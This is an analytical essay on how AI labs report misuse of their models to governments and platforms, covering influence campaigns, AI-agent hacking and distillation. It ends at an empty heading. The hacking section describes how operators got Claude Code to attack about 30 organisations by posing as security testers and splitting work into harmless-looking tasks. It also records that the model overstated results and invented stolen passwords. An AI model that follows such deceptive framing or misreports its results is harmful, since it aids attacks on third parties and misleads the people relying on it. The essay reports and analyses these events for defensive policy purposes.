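OpenAI told the public about this case on 25 February 2026. The latest checks it describes date from 30 November, so it had known the outlines of the case for almost three months. Its report does not name any government or platform that OpenAI told about the user.

Several recipients could have benefited from getting the information earlier. X and YouTube needed the hashtags and account names, and Japan's government needed a description of the plan. The FBI had reason to want the passages about the fake immigration officials, since the US Justice Department had accused Chinese police officers in 2023 of harassing dissidents in America. The Stored Communications Act might have restricted what OpenAI could send Japan from the user's private conversations, but the hashtags were posted publicly.

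OpenAI could also have warned the targets, and it may have done so privately. Google and Apple already notify people they believe state-backed hackers are targeting. AI companies could do the same when a user's reports name a victim who is easy to reach, as several of these dissidents were.

### Later cases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

The two Chinese campaigns that OpenAI exposed in June 2026 were rated 1 and 2, near the bottom of the scale, according to CyberScoop. The operators of one campaign probably worked for a private technology company that had provincial governments as clients, and they also tried to harass Li Ying.

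Two Russian operations reached further by using other people's credibility. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel that published an index praising Russia's sovereignty. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copies. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that researchers said the institute had listed them falsely. OpenAI placed the campaign at the low end of Category Three.

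In October, OpenAI gave its first Category Five rating to a Russian operation in Latin America. The operators claimed to have impersonated an education authority in Peru and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews in the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's admirers from entering the country, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

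The same OpenAI report covers an Iranian operation, rated Category Four, that placed almost 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists. One of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). OpenAI shared information on both operations with "the relevant authorities", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Bot Mutiny, a small news site, does not name the authorities, and larger outlets did not mention the sharing.

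Anthropic described nine influence operations in its September report and rated eight. Only one, a Russian operation in the Central African Republic, reached Category Four. A local radio station broadcast its material every day. Anthropic did not rate four accounts that produced content for Russian state media, but it found the widest real audiences where state media broadcast the content.

In five of the nine cases, Anthropic mentions sharing indicators with platforms, industry partners or research groups. It names no government as a recipient in any of them. Anthropic also received tips. The research project All Eyes on Wagner alerted it to the operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI's information about banned users who had returned led it to the one in Kenya.

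Governments might have learned something by comparing Anthropic's evidence with OpenAI's. Anthropic linked its Central African case to Politology, a successor to the influence branch of the Wagner mercenary group. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Russian users in Latin America asked about Politology "far more" than about any other Russian organisation. This is weak evidence for a common sponsor, but an agency with both companies' indicators could look for shared accounts, payments or servers.

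Google's findings are consistent with the low ratings. Its January 2025 study of Gemini found that influence operators sought help with tasks such as translation and drafting, and that Iranian groups accounted for three-quarters of this use. A year later, Google still had not seen propagandists gain breakthrough capabilities. Google can also close propagandists' YouTube channels itself, while OpenAI and Anthropic have to persuade another company to act.

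In scam cases, too, AI companies mostly share information with other companies. The recipients Anthropic names are largely firms such as Apple, Google and other labs, which can block a fraudulent app or account long before the police find its owner. OpenAI's February report describes scammers, very likely in Cambodia, who posed as lawyers and as the FBI's complaint centre to steal from people who had already lost money to fraud. The FBI had publicly warned about this scam in August 2025. OpenAI says it is committed to working with "industry peers and authorities" against scams, but does not say what it shared in this case or with whom.

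### When the misuser is a government

When a lab refers a user to the police, the right force is normally the one where the user lives. In the Takaichi case, that would have meant reporting the user to the organisation that probably employed them.

Anthropic's surveillance cases raise the same problem. A consultant to Mali's national security authorities used Claude to build a system that could intercept communications on all the country's mobile networks. In China, a single office of a unit that gathers intelligence on religious affairs used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month, work that once needed many teams of analysts. Another user, whose aims matched those of Chinese state security, tried to recruit informants on Uyghur soldiers in Syria. The user spoke no Arabic, so Claude wrote the messages in the local dialect and translated the replies. The user also looked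 for people with relatives still in Xinjiang, whom the Chinese authorities could threaten.

Some of the governments linked to these operations are American partners. Anthropic linked a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood to officials of the United Arab Emirates with high confidence. The user ran about 300 fake influencer accounts, copied the identity of a Swiss organisation, compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament, and wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic says it gave indicators to industry partners. The rest of its findings would have been most useful to the Swiss organisation, the European Parliament and the UN. If Anthropic told only the US government, American officials could keep quiet to avoid offending a partner.

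A Turkish technology company used Claude to build an election platform with about 1,000 fake accounts, and one request was for a million artificial views for Malaysia's sitting prime minister. The obvious agency to notify was Malaysia's communications regulator, but the company had also pursued a contract with that regulator. Anthropic found no evidence that the company got the contract.

When a government may be behind the misuse, a lab should decide whom to tell based on who the targets are, and it should send even those recipients as little personal information as possible. For example, a network aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition group used Claude to profile people inside Iran, including their arrest histories. Those profiles would endanger the people in them if the Iranian government obtained them, and a platform could close the network's fake accounts without seeing the profiles.

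### Closed offices in Washington

Until 2025, a lab could report foreign propaganda to several specialised US government offices. The Trump administration has since closed or shrunk them.

| Office | Earlier role | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign Influence Task Force, FBI | Investigated covert foreign campaigns and briefed platforms | Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded it in February 2025 |
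| Election security teams at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency | Helped election officials deal with foreign interference and false claims | CISA put staff on leave in February 2025 and paused the work for a review |
| Global Engagement Center, State Department | Exposed foreign propaganda aimed at other countries | Its mandate lapsed in December 2024, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed its successor in April 2025 |
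| Foreign Malign Influence Center, Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Brought together the intelligence agencies' findings | Director Tulsi Gabbard announced in August 2025 that she would wind it down and move its core functions elsewhere |

The administration argued that work of this kind had been used to censor Americans. None of these decisions created a new office for companies to contact. The FBI is probably still the main American recipient of such reports, because it investigates foreign agents and the harassment of dissidents, and OpenAI already sends it information about threats of violence. But it no longer has a task force dedicated to connecting a report about a few dozen fake accounts with other evidence.

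European governments have kept or expanded such offices. France has Viginum, which detects foreign digital interference, and Sweden has a Psychological Defence Agency. The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, tracks foreign information manipulation and runs an alert system that connects the member states. In Britain, a team in the technology ministry monitors online disinformation. These bodies could plausibly receive reports of cases like the Burke Institute, which targeted Germany and France, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic names any of them in its accounts of the influence cases.

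### *Murthy v. Missouri*

The dispute over censorship had already reached the Supreme Court. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued federal officials for pressing platforms to remove posts, mainly about COVID-19 and elections. The First Amendment prohibits the government from suppressing lawful speech, so officials may not coerce a private company into removing it, though they may try to persuade the company to do so.

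In July 2023, a federal judge sharply restricted contacts between several agencies and the platforms. Meta said that the government then stopped sending it warnings about foreign election interference. In June 2024, the Supreme Court ruled in *Murthy v. Missouri* that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue. They had not shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removals, or that officials were likely to cause more. The Court therefore did not decide whether the officials had coerced the platforms or only tried to persuade them.

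A lab can tell the government about a propaganda network without violating the First Amendment, but the legal risk begins when an official acts on the information. Suppose OpenAI had told the FBI about the Chinese campaign against American data centres, and an agent had then asked X to look at 40 accounts. The campaign's posts linked to real news stories and made arguments that many Americans also make. If one of the 40 users turned out to be an American with no connection to the campaign, the agent's request could become evidence in a First Amendment lawsuit against the government. Foreigners abroad have no First Amendment rights, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1965 that Americans have a right to receive foreign propaganda.

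A January 2025 executive order also forbids officials from unconstitutionally restricting Americans' speech. A cautious official may therefore pass nothing on. A lab has little reason to send reports that nobody will use, and by sending them it also risks looking like the government's censor.

Labs can avoid much of this difficulty by sending lists of accounts directly to the platforms and giving governments a description of the operation. The platforms can then decide under their own rules what to remove, without a request from an official. Meta, for example, acted against the Burke Institute's network on Facebook and Instagram after reviewing information from OpenAI.

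### What the reports achieved

That action is the clearest result of the 2026 reports. According to Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Meta also found that the operators had tried to place papers by invented authors on real academic websites. After the October report, Middle East Monitor took down the author pages of the fake Iranian journalists it had published. Officials in Ecuador and Bolivia had denied some of the Russian operation's stories, but they did so months before OpenAI published anything.

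Brandt, a former director of the Foreign Malign Influence Center, argues that regular reports from AI labs would create a public record, give journalists and researchers leads, and let other companies act. Her argument is stronger now that fewer American officials work on foreign influence operations.

Critics can reply that most of these operations reached almost nobody. None of the first five that OpenAI exposed scored above Category Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). The ratings have risen since, but companies choose which cases to publish, so the increase does not prove that propaganda in general has become more effective.

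Using AI to write posts also does not seem to determine how large an audience they reach. In one Russian case from OpenAI's February report, six X accounts posted a batch of tweets generated from a single prompt. One tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. OpenAI similarly found that the Russian and Iranian operations of October closely resembled those from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier.

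Anthropic answers that it often catches operations before they can build an audience. This is plausible for the French company's fake news sites, which had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages with little response. But the sites might not have built an audience even if Anthropic hadn't caught them.

The criticism justifies handling routine propaganda with little urgency. For a Category One campaign, a lab can send the indicators to the platforms and include the case in its next report. It should contact authorities promptly when operators threaten individuals, impersonate officials or prepare to interfere in an election, regardless of audience size.

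Publicity also has a drawback, because operators need to impress their superiors and can use it to do so. OpenAI found that the Russians in Latin America took credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI's Category Five rating gave them a success they could truthfully report.

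## AI agents used for hacking: the espionage campaign of 2025 and its successors

Hacking can do great damage unnoticed, whereas a propaganda campaign does little harm if nobody reads it. Break-ins also leave technical traces, so an AI company that discovers one can often give other defenders something specific to search for. Anthropic's main disclosures about hacking, in November 2025 and September 2026, differ most in whether they included such information. They concern AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, using other software as tools.

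### The campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged suspicious use of Claude Code. Investigators found that a group the company named GTG-1002 was running several copies of the agent at once to attack about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), only "a handful" of the attacks succeeded.

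Human operators chose the targets. Claude then examined each target's systems, looked for weaknesses, broke in where it could, and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. The operators had told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They also divided each attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work of running the attacks, not counting preparation. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. Anthropic's Jacob Klein said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that humans built the software that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part. He thought the campaign would have taken about ten people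 without Claude.

Claude frequently overstated what it had found and occasionally invented data. Some of the passwords it claimed to have stolen didn't work, and some of the discoveries it presented as important were public information. The operators therefore had to check its results, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but its report gave no evidence for this. Klein later said that the campaign's infrastructure and behaviour resembled those of known Chinese groups, and that its targets would interest China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers also kept office hours, took weekends off and paused for a Chinese holiday. Office hours are weak evidence, because many people in the same time zone keep them and a group elsewhere could imitate them. The similarities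 to known groups are more persuasive, but Anthropic did not publish the details.

The company detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate", and coordinated with authorities. It published its report on 13 November, about two months after detection. It did not name the authorities or say how many of the 30 organisations it had warned.

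### A warning without indicators

The report contained no indicators of compromise, and several security researchers criticised it for omitting them. Kevin Beaumont wrote that "in terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report", and that defenders could already detect the off-the-shelf tools it described. A consultant quoted by The Stack rated it "90% Flex 10% Value". BleepingComputer asked for technical information and got no answer, according to a copy of its article in the AI Incident Database.

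Klein replied that Anthropic had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements, but had not wanted to make them public.

Anthropic had some reason for discretion, because attackers can learn from a published list of their servers which ones investigators have found. The group also relied mostly on open-source tools rather than its own malware, so there were probably few distinctive file signatures to publish.

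But private sharing reaches only organisations that have an agreement or that the lab already knows are victims. A chemical manufacturer without an agreement could not check whether the group had attacked it too. Checking mattered because Anthropic saw signs that the group had handed its access to other teams, which could have stayed inside victims' networks after Anthropic closed the group's accounts. Even if the IP addresses were two months old, a company could have searched its past traffic for them.

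Indicators also let outsiders check a claim. If a report lists a server's address, and a bank finds it in its September records, the bank has evidence that does not depend on Anthropic's word. Without indicators, almost everyone had to rely on Anthropic. When the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) wrote to the company about the campaign, it cited only Anthropic's report and a Wall Street Journal article on the same disclosure.

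Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, praised Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know which tasks AI had really accelerated and how often humans had stepped in. She suggested that prompts, code samples and examples of failure would help defenders. As with the biology cases, a lab could show such details to outside experts in confidence.

### Questions from Congress

The House Committee on Homeland Security asked Dario Amodei to testify. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests Claude for dangerous capabilities, appeared at the hearing on 17 December 2025. The committee published the transcript as *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

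Several members tried to find out who in the government handles such information. Dale Strong asked what the Department of Homeland Security and its agency CISA can see when hackers misuse AI. Graham said he was not familiar with the specifics. Josh Brecheen asked which division of the department he should thank for working with Anthropic. Graham could not name one but offered to follow up.

Graham runs a research team and may not deal with these agencies himself, so his answers do not show that Anthropic had told them nothing. Still, the committee that oversees the department could not learn at the hearing whether the department had received a warning.

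Members also seemed unsure whom the hackers had attacked. Seth Magaziner called the campaign an attack "against our country", and one witness wrote of targets across the United States, but Graham's written statement described the targets as "foreign governments and global companies". Anthropic could have published a list of the affected countries without identifying any victim, and Congress would have known how much the attacks concerned the United States.

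Magaziner asked why detection had taken two weeks. Graham answered that the group had hidden where its traffic came from, split the work into harmless-looking parts and deceived the model. He also said Anthropic had shared indicators with other frontier labs so they could look for similar campaigns.

### Spies and extortionists in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes several later groups, including GTG-20006, a Russian-linked espionage group whose AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever security products detected it. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies and companies that make military drones.

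The group stole email from at least eight organisations and the complete development software for a drone's vision system. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. It broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi networks to reach the guests, particularly people connected with Ukraine.

Anthropic writes that its attribution is "consistent with public reporting linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard". The American and British governments attribute Midnight Blizzard to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

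The same report describes criminals who Anthropic suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider and got into airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. They also broke into another software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In the same operation, they copied login tokens from more than 40 corporate networks.

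Some of these thefts took only a few hours from first access to bulk copying. A warning a week later cannot prevent such a theft, but it can still limit the damage, because a stolen login token may work until it expires or somebody cancels it. Each of the 40 companies therefore needed to know quickly. Most of them may have had no relationship with Anthropic, in which case Anthropic would have had to reach them through the software provider or a government agency.

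Anthropic says it contacted government authorities, industry partners and victims about the ShinyHunters affiliates. Its account of GTG-20006 names no recipients.

The report also describes GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking hackers who used Claude to find previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Anthropic mentions bans and extra monitoring in this case, but not whether it told the product's manufacturer, which it may well have done. Unknown flaws are among the most urgent things for a lab to report, because every customer remains exposed until the manufacturer fixes them.

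### What Microsoft's report confirmed

On 31 July 2026, about six weeks before Anthropic published its report, Microsoft (2026) described the hotel Wi-Fi attacks, which it called CaptiveCrunch. It thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for "their collaboration and support during this investigation". This acknowledgement is the best public evidence in these cases that a lab's information helped another defender.

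Anthropic and Microsoft both describe hijacked hotel networks, fake software updates and the theft of Microsoft 365 accounts. Anthropic lists "CloudSyncSvc" among the group's malware, and Microsoft found a malicious program that posed as a "Cloud Sync Service".

The companies could also see complementary parts of the attack. Microsoft could see attacks on its customers' computers and accounts, while Anthropic could see the hackers choose targets and instruct their agents. But Microsoft does not say what either lab contributed, so it is unclear whether Microsoft would have found the campaign without the labs' help.

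The companies' agreement on attribution is weaker evidence than independent findings would be, because they worked together and Anthropic refers to public reporting. Microsoft bases its judgement on technical similarities to earlier Midnight Blizzard operations and on the choice of victims. According to CPO Magazine, the security company ReliaQuest described a similar campaign linked to a group from Russia's military intelligence. A government that wants to impose sanctions needs to know which Russian service is responsible, but a hotel guest's employer can block the attack without that information.

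| | Anthropic on GTG-1002, November 2025 | Microsoft on CaptiveCrunch, July 2026 | Anthropic on GTG-20006, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | None | Four domains, six IP addresses, two file signatures | Yes |
| Malware | No names; mostly open-source tools | Two programs and the hackers' control panel, in detail | Names of several programs |
| Evidence for attribution | None in the report | Similarities to earlier operations, choice of victims | Language, methods, choice of victims |
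| Date of detection | Mid-September 2025 | Early May 2026 for the hotel attacks | Not stated |

The September 2026 report is much more useful to defenders than the 2025 report, in part because it lists indicators for the ShinyHunters affiliates, including IP addresses and the identifiers of their Telegram groups. However, it gives no dates for when Anthropic detected either group of hackers or warned anyone, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the warnings took.

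Microsoft's list shows why speed matters. Nine of its 12 indicators first appeared in July, the month Microsoft published them. If Microsoft had waited two months, as Anthropic did with its 2025 report, the hackers could have replaced many of their servers, and the list would mainly have helped companies search old traffic. For the same reason, Anthropic's private cooperation with Microsoft in the summer probably protected more people than the indicators Anthropic published in September.

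### Arrests, takedowns and official warnings

No public record appears to link an arrest or server seizure to Anthropic's information about GTG-1002, GTG-20006 or the ShinyHunters affiliates. Anthropic mentions bans and contact with authorities, but no arrests. It says it notified victims in two of the three cases, but it does not name the victims, and none seems to have publicly confirmed receiving a warning.

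ThaiCERT, Thailand's cyber response team, issued an alert about the hotel attacks on 27 July, four days before Microsoft's report. The alert, *Attack via Hotel Wi-Fi Targets Microsoft 365 Account Credentials* (2026), credits "security researchers" and mentions no AI lab. ReliaQuest had published its findings on 23 July, so ThaiCERT could easily have written the alert without help from Anthropic or OpenAI.

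The information may have been useful even though no results are visible. Intelligence agencies rarely explain how they learned of an operation, and investigations of hackers can take years. Western police also cannot arrest most Russian intelligence officers, though they may be able to arrest some of the extortionists.

Agencies could credit a lab when its information leads to an alert, as Microsoft did, so that labs can see their work was used. A single sentence would be enough, though agencies would sometimes have to stay silent to protect an investigation.

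### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

A company may worry about being sued if it tells others about an attack. Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to reduce this fear. The act lets companies share information about cyber threats with one another and with the federal government, but does not require them to.

According to Inside Privacy, the Act limits companies' liability for sharing information, exempts what they share from public-records requests, and protects legal privileges such as the confidentiality of lawyers' advice. The law firm Hunton adds that the Act restricts how regulators may use the information. Without that restriction, a company that reported an attack could give a regulator evidence against itself.

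The Act protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators", a legal term that covers more than domains and file signatures. They include information necessary to describe or identify things like hostile scanning of a network, a software flaw, a method of getting past a security control, a trick that makes an employee let the attacker in, or the harm from an attack. They also include other attributes of a threat, unless another law forbids disclosing them.

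Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove any information that is not directly related to the threat if it knows that the information identifies a particular person. In the invented hospital case, the company could share the imitation web address and the wording of the phishing emails, but it would normally have to remove the names of the 212 employees.

A company that shares indicators with the federal government generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's system, which CISA operates, to be protected from lawsuits. The Act also permits the company to send an indicator straight to the FBI, but generally without the same protection.

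The Act's sharing provisions do not cover foreign governments, and many of GTG-20006's targets belonged to the Ukrainian government. Anthropic could probably have warned these targets lawfully, but the Act would not have protected it if somebody had sued. It could instead have sent the indicators to CISA and hoped that CISA would forward them quickly.

### Which of a lab's evidence fits the Act

Congress wrote the definition for companies that defend computer networks. An AI lab has some of the same evidence as those companies, but much of the evidence that sets it apart from them fits the definition poorly.

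| A lab's evidence | Fit with the Act's definition |
|---|---|
| Domain, IP address or file signature from an attack | Good |
| Unknown flaw in a security product | Good |
| Description of how the hackers carried out the attack | Good |
| Prompt that tricked the model into helping | Uncertain |
| Account holder's name and payment card | Depends on how closely they relate to the attack |
| Complete conversations | Poor |
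| Test results showing that a new model is better at hacking | Poor |

Prompts are hard to classify because the Act defines a security control as a measure that protects an information system or the data in it. Claude's refusals are meant to protect other people from its users, so someone who talks Claude out of refusing has not necessarily defeated a security control. A lab can argue that a deceptive prompt is part of the threat if it was one step in an attack on, for example, a bank's network. This argument seems reasonable for GTG-1002, whose operators posed as security testers, but the Act does not mention AI models.

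When a lab shares account data with a government, it can include a hacker's name and email address if they relate directly to the threat. But when hackers use a stolen API key, as the ShinyHunters affiliates did, the account details belong to a victim, and the lab would have to recognise this before sending them.

Whole conversations contain far more information than a description of an attack requires. GTG-20006 used AI to organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, so records of such work may include victims' letters and passwords. A lab would do better to share only the relevant instructions and withhold the rest until an authority obtains a warrant.

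How a prompt is classified also affects the conflict with the Stored Communications Act. The 2015 Act allows companies to share indicators despite other laws, so it could protect a lab that discloses a prompt showing how a hacker exploited a particular flaw. But if the prompt fits only the general category of "other attributes", the 2015 Act doesn't protect the lab when another law forbids the disclosure. A cautious lawyer may therefore advise a lab to send a description of the prompt instead.

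The Act also excludes conduct that merely breaks a service's consumer terms, so using Claude from a prohibited country is not by itself a cyber threat. The Act does not help much with threats of violence, dangerous biology or propaganda either, unless the case also involves an attack on a computer system.

Congress could fix part of this by stating that the definition includes methods of getting an AI model to assist an attack. It should not simply add prompts and account data, because many of them contain private information that no defender needs.

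### A law that keeps expiring

The Act expired on 30 September 2025 after ten years. Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) reports. It then lapsed again until 3 February, when President Trump signed a law extending it to 30 September 2026. The extension applied retroactively to the original expiry date, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*.

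The first lapse began shortly after Anthropic's ten-day response to GTG-1002 and ended the day before the company published its report. If Anthropic was still sending indicators to other companies in October, it did so without knowing whether Congress would restore the Act's protection. Nothing suggests that the lapse stopped Anthropic from sharing them.

Errol Weiss, the security chief of an organisation through which healthcare companies exchange threat information, told Paubox that the lapse had almost no effect on sharing among its members. They already shared information routinely through it. A lab sending an agency an unusual kind of evidence for the first time would have more reason to consult its lawyers, who would be more cautious if the law were uncertain.

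In September 2026, Congress moved the Act's expiry date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). On 8 December, the House introduced a spending bill that would extend the Act again and fund the government until 19 March (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

The main obstacle to a longer renewal is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He insists on adding a provision about speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a renewal of several years. Business groups want ten years and told Congress in November that AI threats had made renewal urgent, according to Geller's *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (2026).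 Paul is due to leave the chairmanship, so a long renewal may become easier in 2027.

### Embarrassment, customers and marketing

Even with complete legal protection, a lab would have commercial reasons to disclose little. When it reports that hackers used its model, it also admits that its safeguards failed. At the hearing, Magaziner told Graham that a request to look for vulnerabilities seemed like something a system ought to flag instantly. This was a little unfair, since security professionals make such requests every day, but a company that discloses misuse has to expect such criticism.

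Anthropic pointed out that nobody had broken into its own systems. Graham said so about GTG-1002, and the 2026 report says so about the stolen API keys, which came from customers. The distinction is accurate and important, and it also shows that the company feared readers would assume its systems had been breached.

A lab must also consider its customers' reputations. A business whose API key has been stolen may not want anyone else to know, and its contract may restrict what the lab can disclose. These are good reasons to leave the business's name out of a public report, but much weaker reasons to delay a private warning, because the lab can tell the business directly and can usually give an agency the hackers' IP address without saying whose network they attacked.

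The hardest case is a breach at a software provider with hundreds of customers. The provider may want time to investigate before it tells them, while their data remains at risk. A lab could warn the provider first and set a short deadline for telling customers, perhaps a day if the hackers have working login tokens. After that, the lab could inform CISA or the customers directly.

Disclosure can also benefit a lab, which makes critics suspicious. A claim that Claude can do the work of ten hackers may frighten the public, but it can also impress a company looking for help with its defences. The security researcher Daniel Card called the GTG-1002 report "marketing guff". In the report, Anthropic argued that the abilities that made Claude useful to the hackers also made it "crucial for cyber defense". In written testimony, Graham mentioned Anthropic's rank among the world's most valuable private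 companies, described its security tools, and argued for keeping advanced chips from China.

The suspicion is reasonable, but it does not show that the report was wrong. An advertisement would be unlikely to mention that Claude invented passwords, and Microsoft's investigation later supported parts of Anthropic's account of GTG-20006. Critics have less reason to distrust a disclosure they can check themselves. A list of IP addresses does little for a company's image, but it lets other defenders find out whether the attack happened and whether they were targeted.

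## Distillation: from company complaints to a US government advisory

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. American labs object to the unauthorised kind, in which a competitor collects a model's answers through thousands of disguised accounts and trains a rival model on them. The target is the lab's own model, whereas hackers use AI models to attack other people's systems. A lab that reports distillation is therefore a victim asking for help, and it stands to gain commercially if the government responds.

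### From company complaints to government action

OpenAI had been warning about distillation since early 2025 and took its complaint to Congress. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

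Anthropic's evidence was unusually direct. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours. Anthropic wrote that it was sharing technical indicators with other labs, cloud providers and "relevant authorities", but it didn't name the authorities.

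By early April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect such campaigns, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). In a memorandum released on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused mainly Chinese entities of extracting American models on an industrial scale, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The State Department then accused companies by name in a cable. TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* lists DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the same three companies that Anthropic named in its post.

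On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI published joint advisory AA26-251A, accusing Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. It names six companies and lists the models each one targeted. Anthropic's threat report, which names seven, came out two days later.

The government took two months to respond to Anthropic's post with a memorandum and more than six months to produce technical advice. The publicity did not stop the campaigns. All three companies from February reappear in Anthropic's September report, and when Anthropic banned one large group of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

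### Why Anthropic's figures cannot rank the companies

The table lists the companies alphabetically and gives the number of exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributed to each.

| Company | Anthropic, February (period not stated) | Anthropic, September | Period of the September figure | Named in the advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 | Yes |
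| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | Yes |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure | – | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 | Yes |
| SenseTime | Not named | No figure | – | No |
| StepFun | Not named | Not named | – | Yes |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | No |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Not named | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Yes |

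Moonshot's September total is almost twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's covers only two weeks. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, while Moonshot averaged about 250,000 if its figure covers all three months.

Daily averages are not much more reliable, because they depend on which days Anthropic chose. It attributed over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in ten days of June, or about 300,000 a day, but the 17-day figure averages about 200,000 a day. Anthropic doesn't explain why it chose these periods. It may have picked the busiest days, or the only ones for which it could prove who was responsible.

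The exchanges also served different purposes. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' questions to Claude and passed off the answers as their own models' work. Anthropic found that Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but an exchange that only served a customer is closer to unauthorised resale than to distillation. The counts can also be too low. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so Anthropic could not have linked those conversations to SenseTime at the time.

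DeepSeek's total was about 80 times higher in September than in February, but Anthropic had improved its detection in the meantime and found a new kind of activity, the forwarded questions. If labs want governments to follow the trend, they should count every company over the same month and separate exchanges saved for training from the rest.

### What the agencies asked companies to do

The agencies recommend that American AI companies take three immediate actions. The companies should look for suspicious behaviour, such as new accounts that immediately use their full subscription allowance. They should subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training. And they should share intelligence across model providers, cloud platforms and the aggregators that give customers access to many models, because a distiller who spreads requests over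 several of them may look harmless to each.

None of these three actions involves a report to the agencies. The advisory calls in general terms for information-sharing that includes the US government and allied nations. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies do not say who should convene the exchange or what legal protection the companies would need.

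A lab that wants to report a campaign can contact the FBI. In a different joint advisory from August, the FBI directed companies to its Internet Crime Complaint Center or a local field office. It asked for the date, time and location of the incident, the number of people affected and the type of equipment involved. Those details suit a break-in at one company much better than a campaign that uses thousands of accounts at several providers. For distillation, the agencies could have asked for the suspected company, the period, the number of exchanges, the capabilities targeted and the lab's confidence in the attribution, most of which Anthropic already publishes.

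The advice to alter answers secretly makes accurate sharing more important. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that every false positive is an ordinary customer who gets worse answers and has no way of knowing. If labs pass each other lists of suspects, a business that one lab wrongly suspects could get worse answers from all of them. A lab that receives such a list should check its own evidence before acting, and the sender should tell the lab if a suspicion turns out to be wrong.

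### Where the government's facts came from

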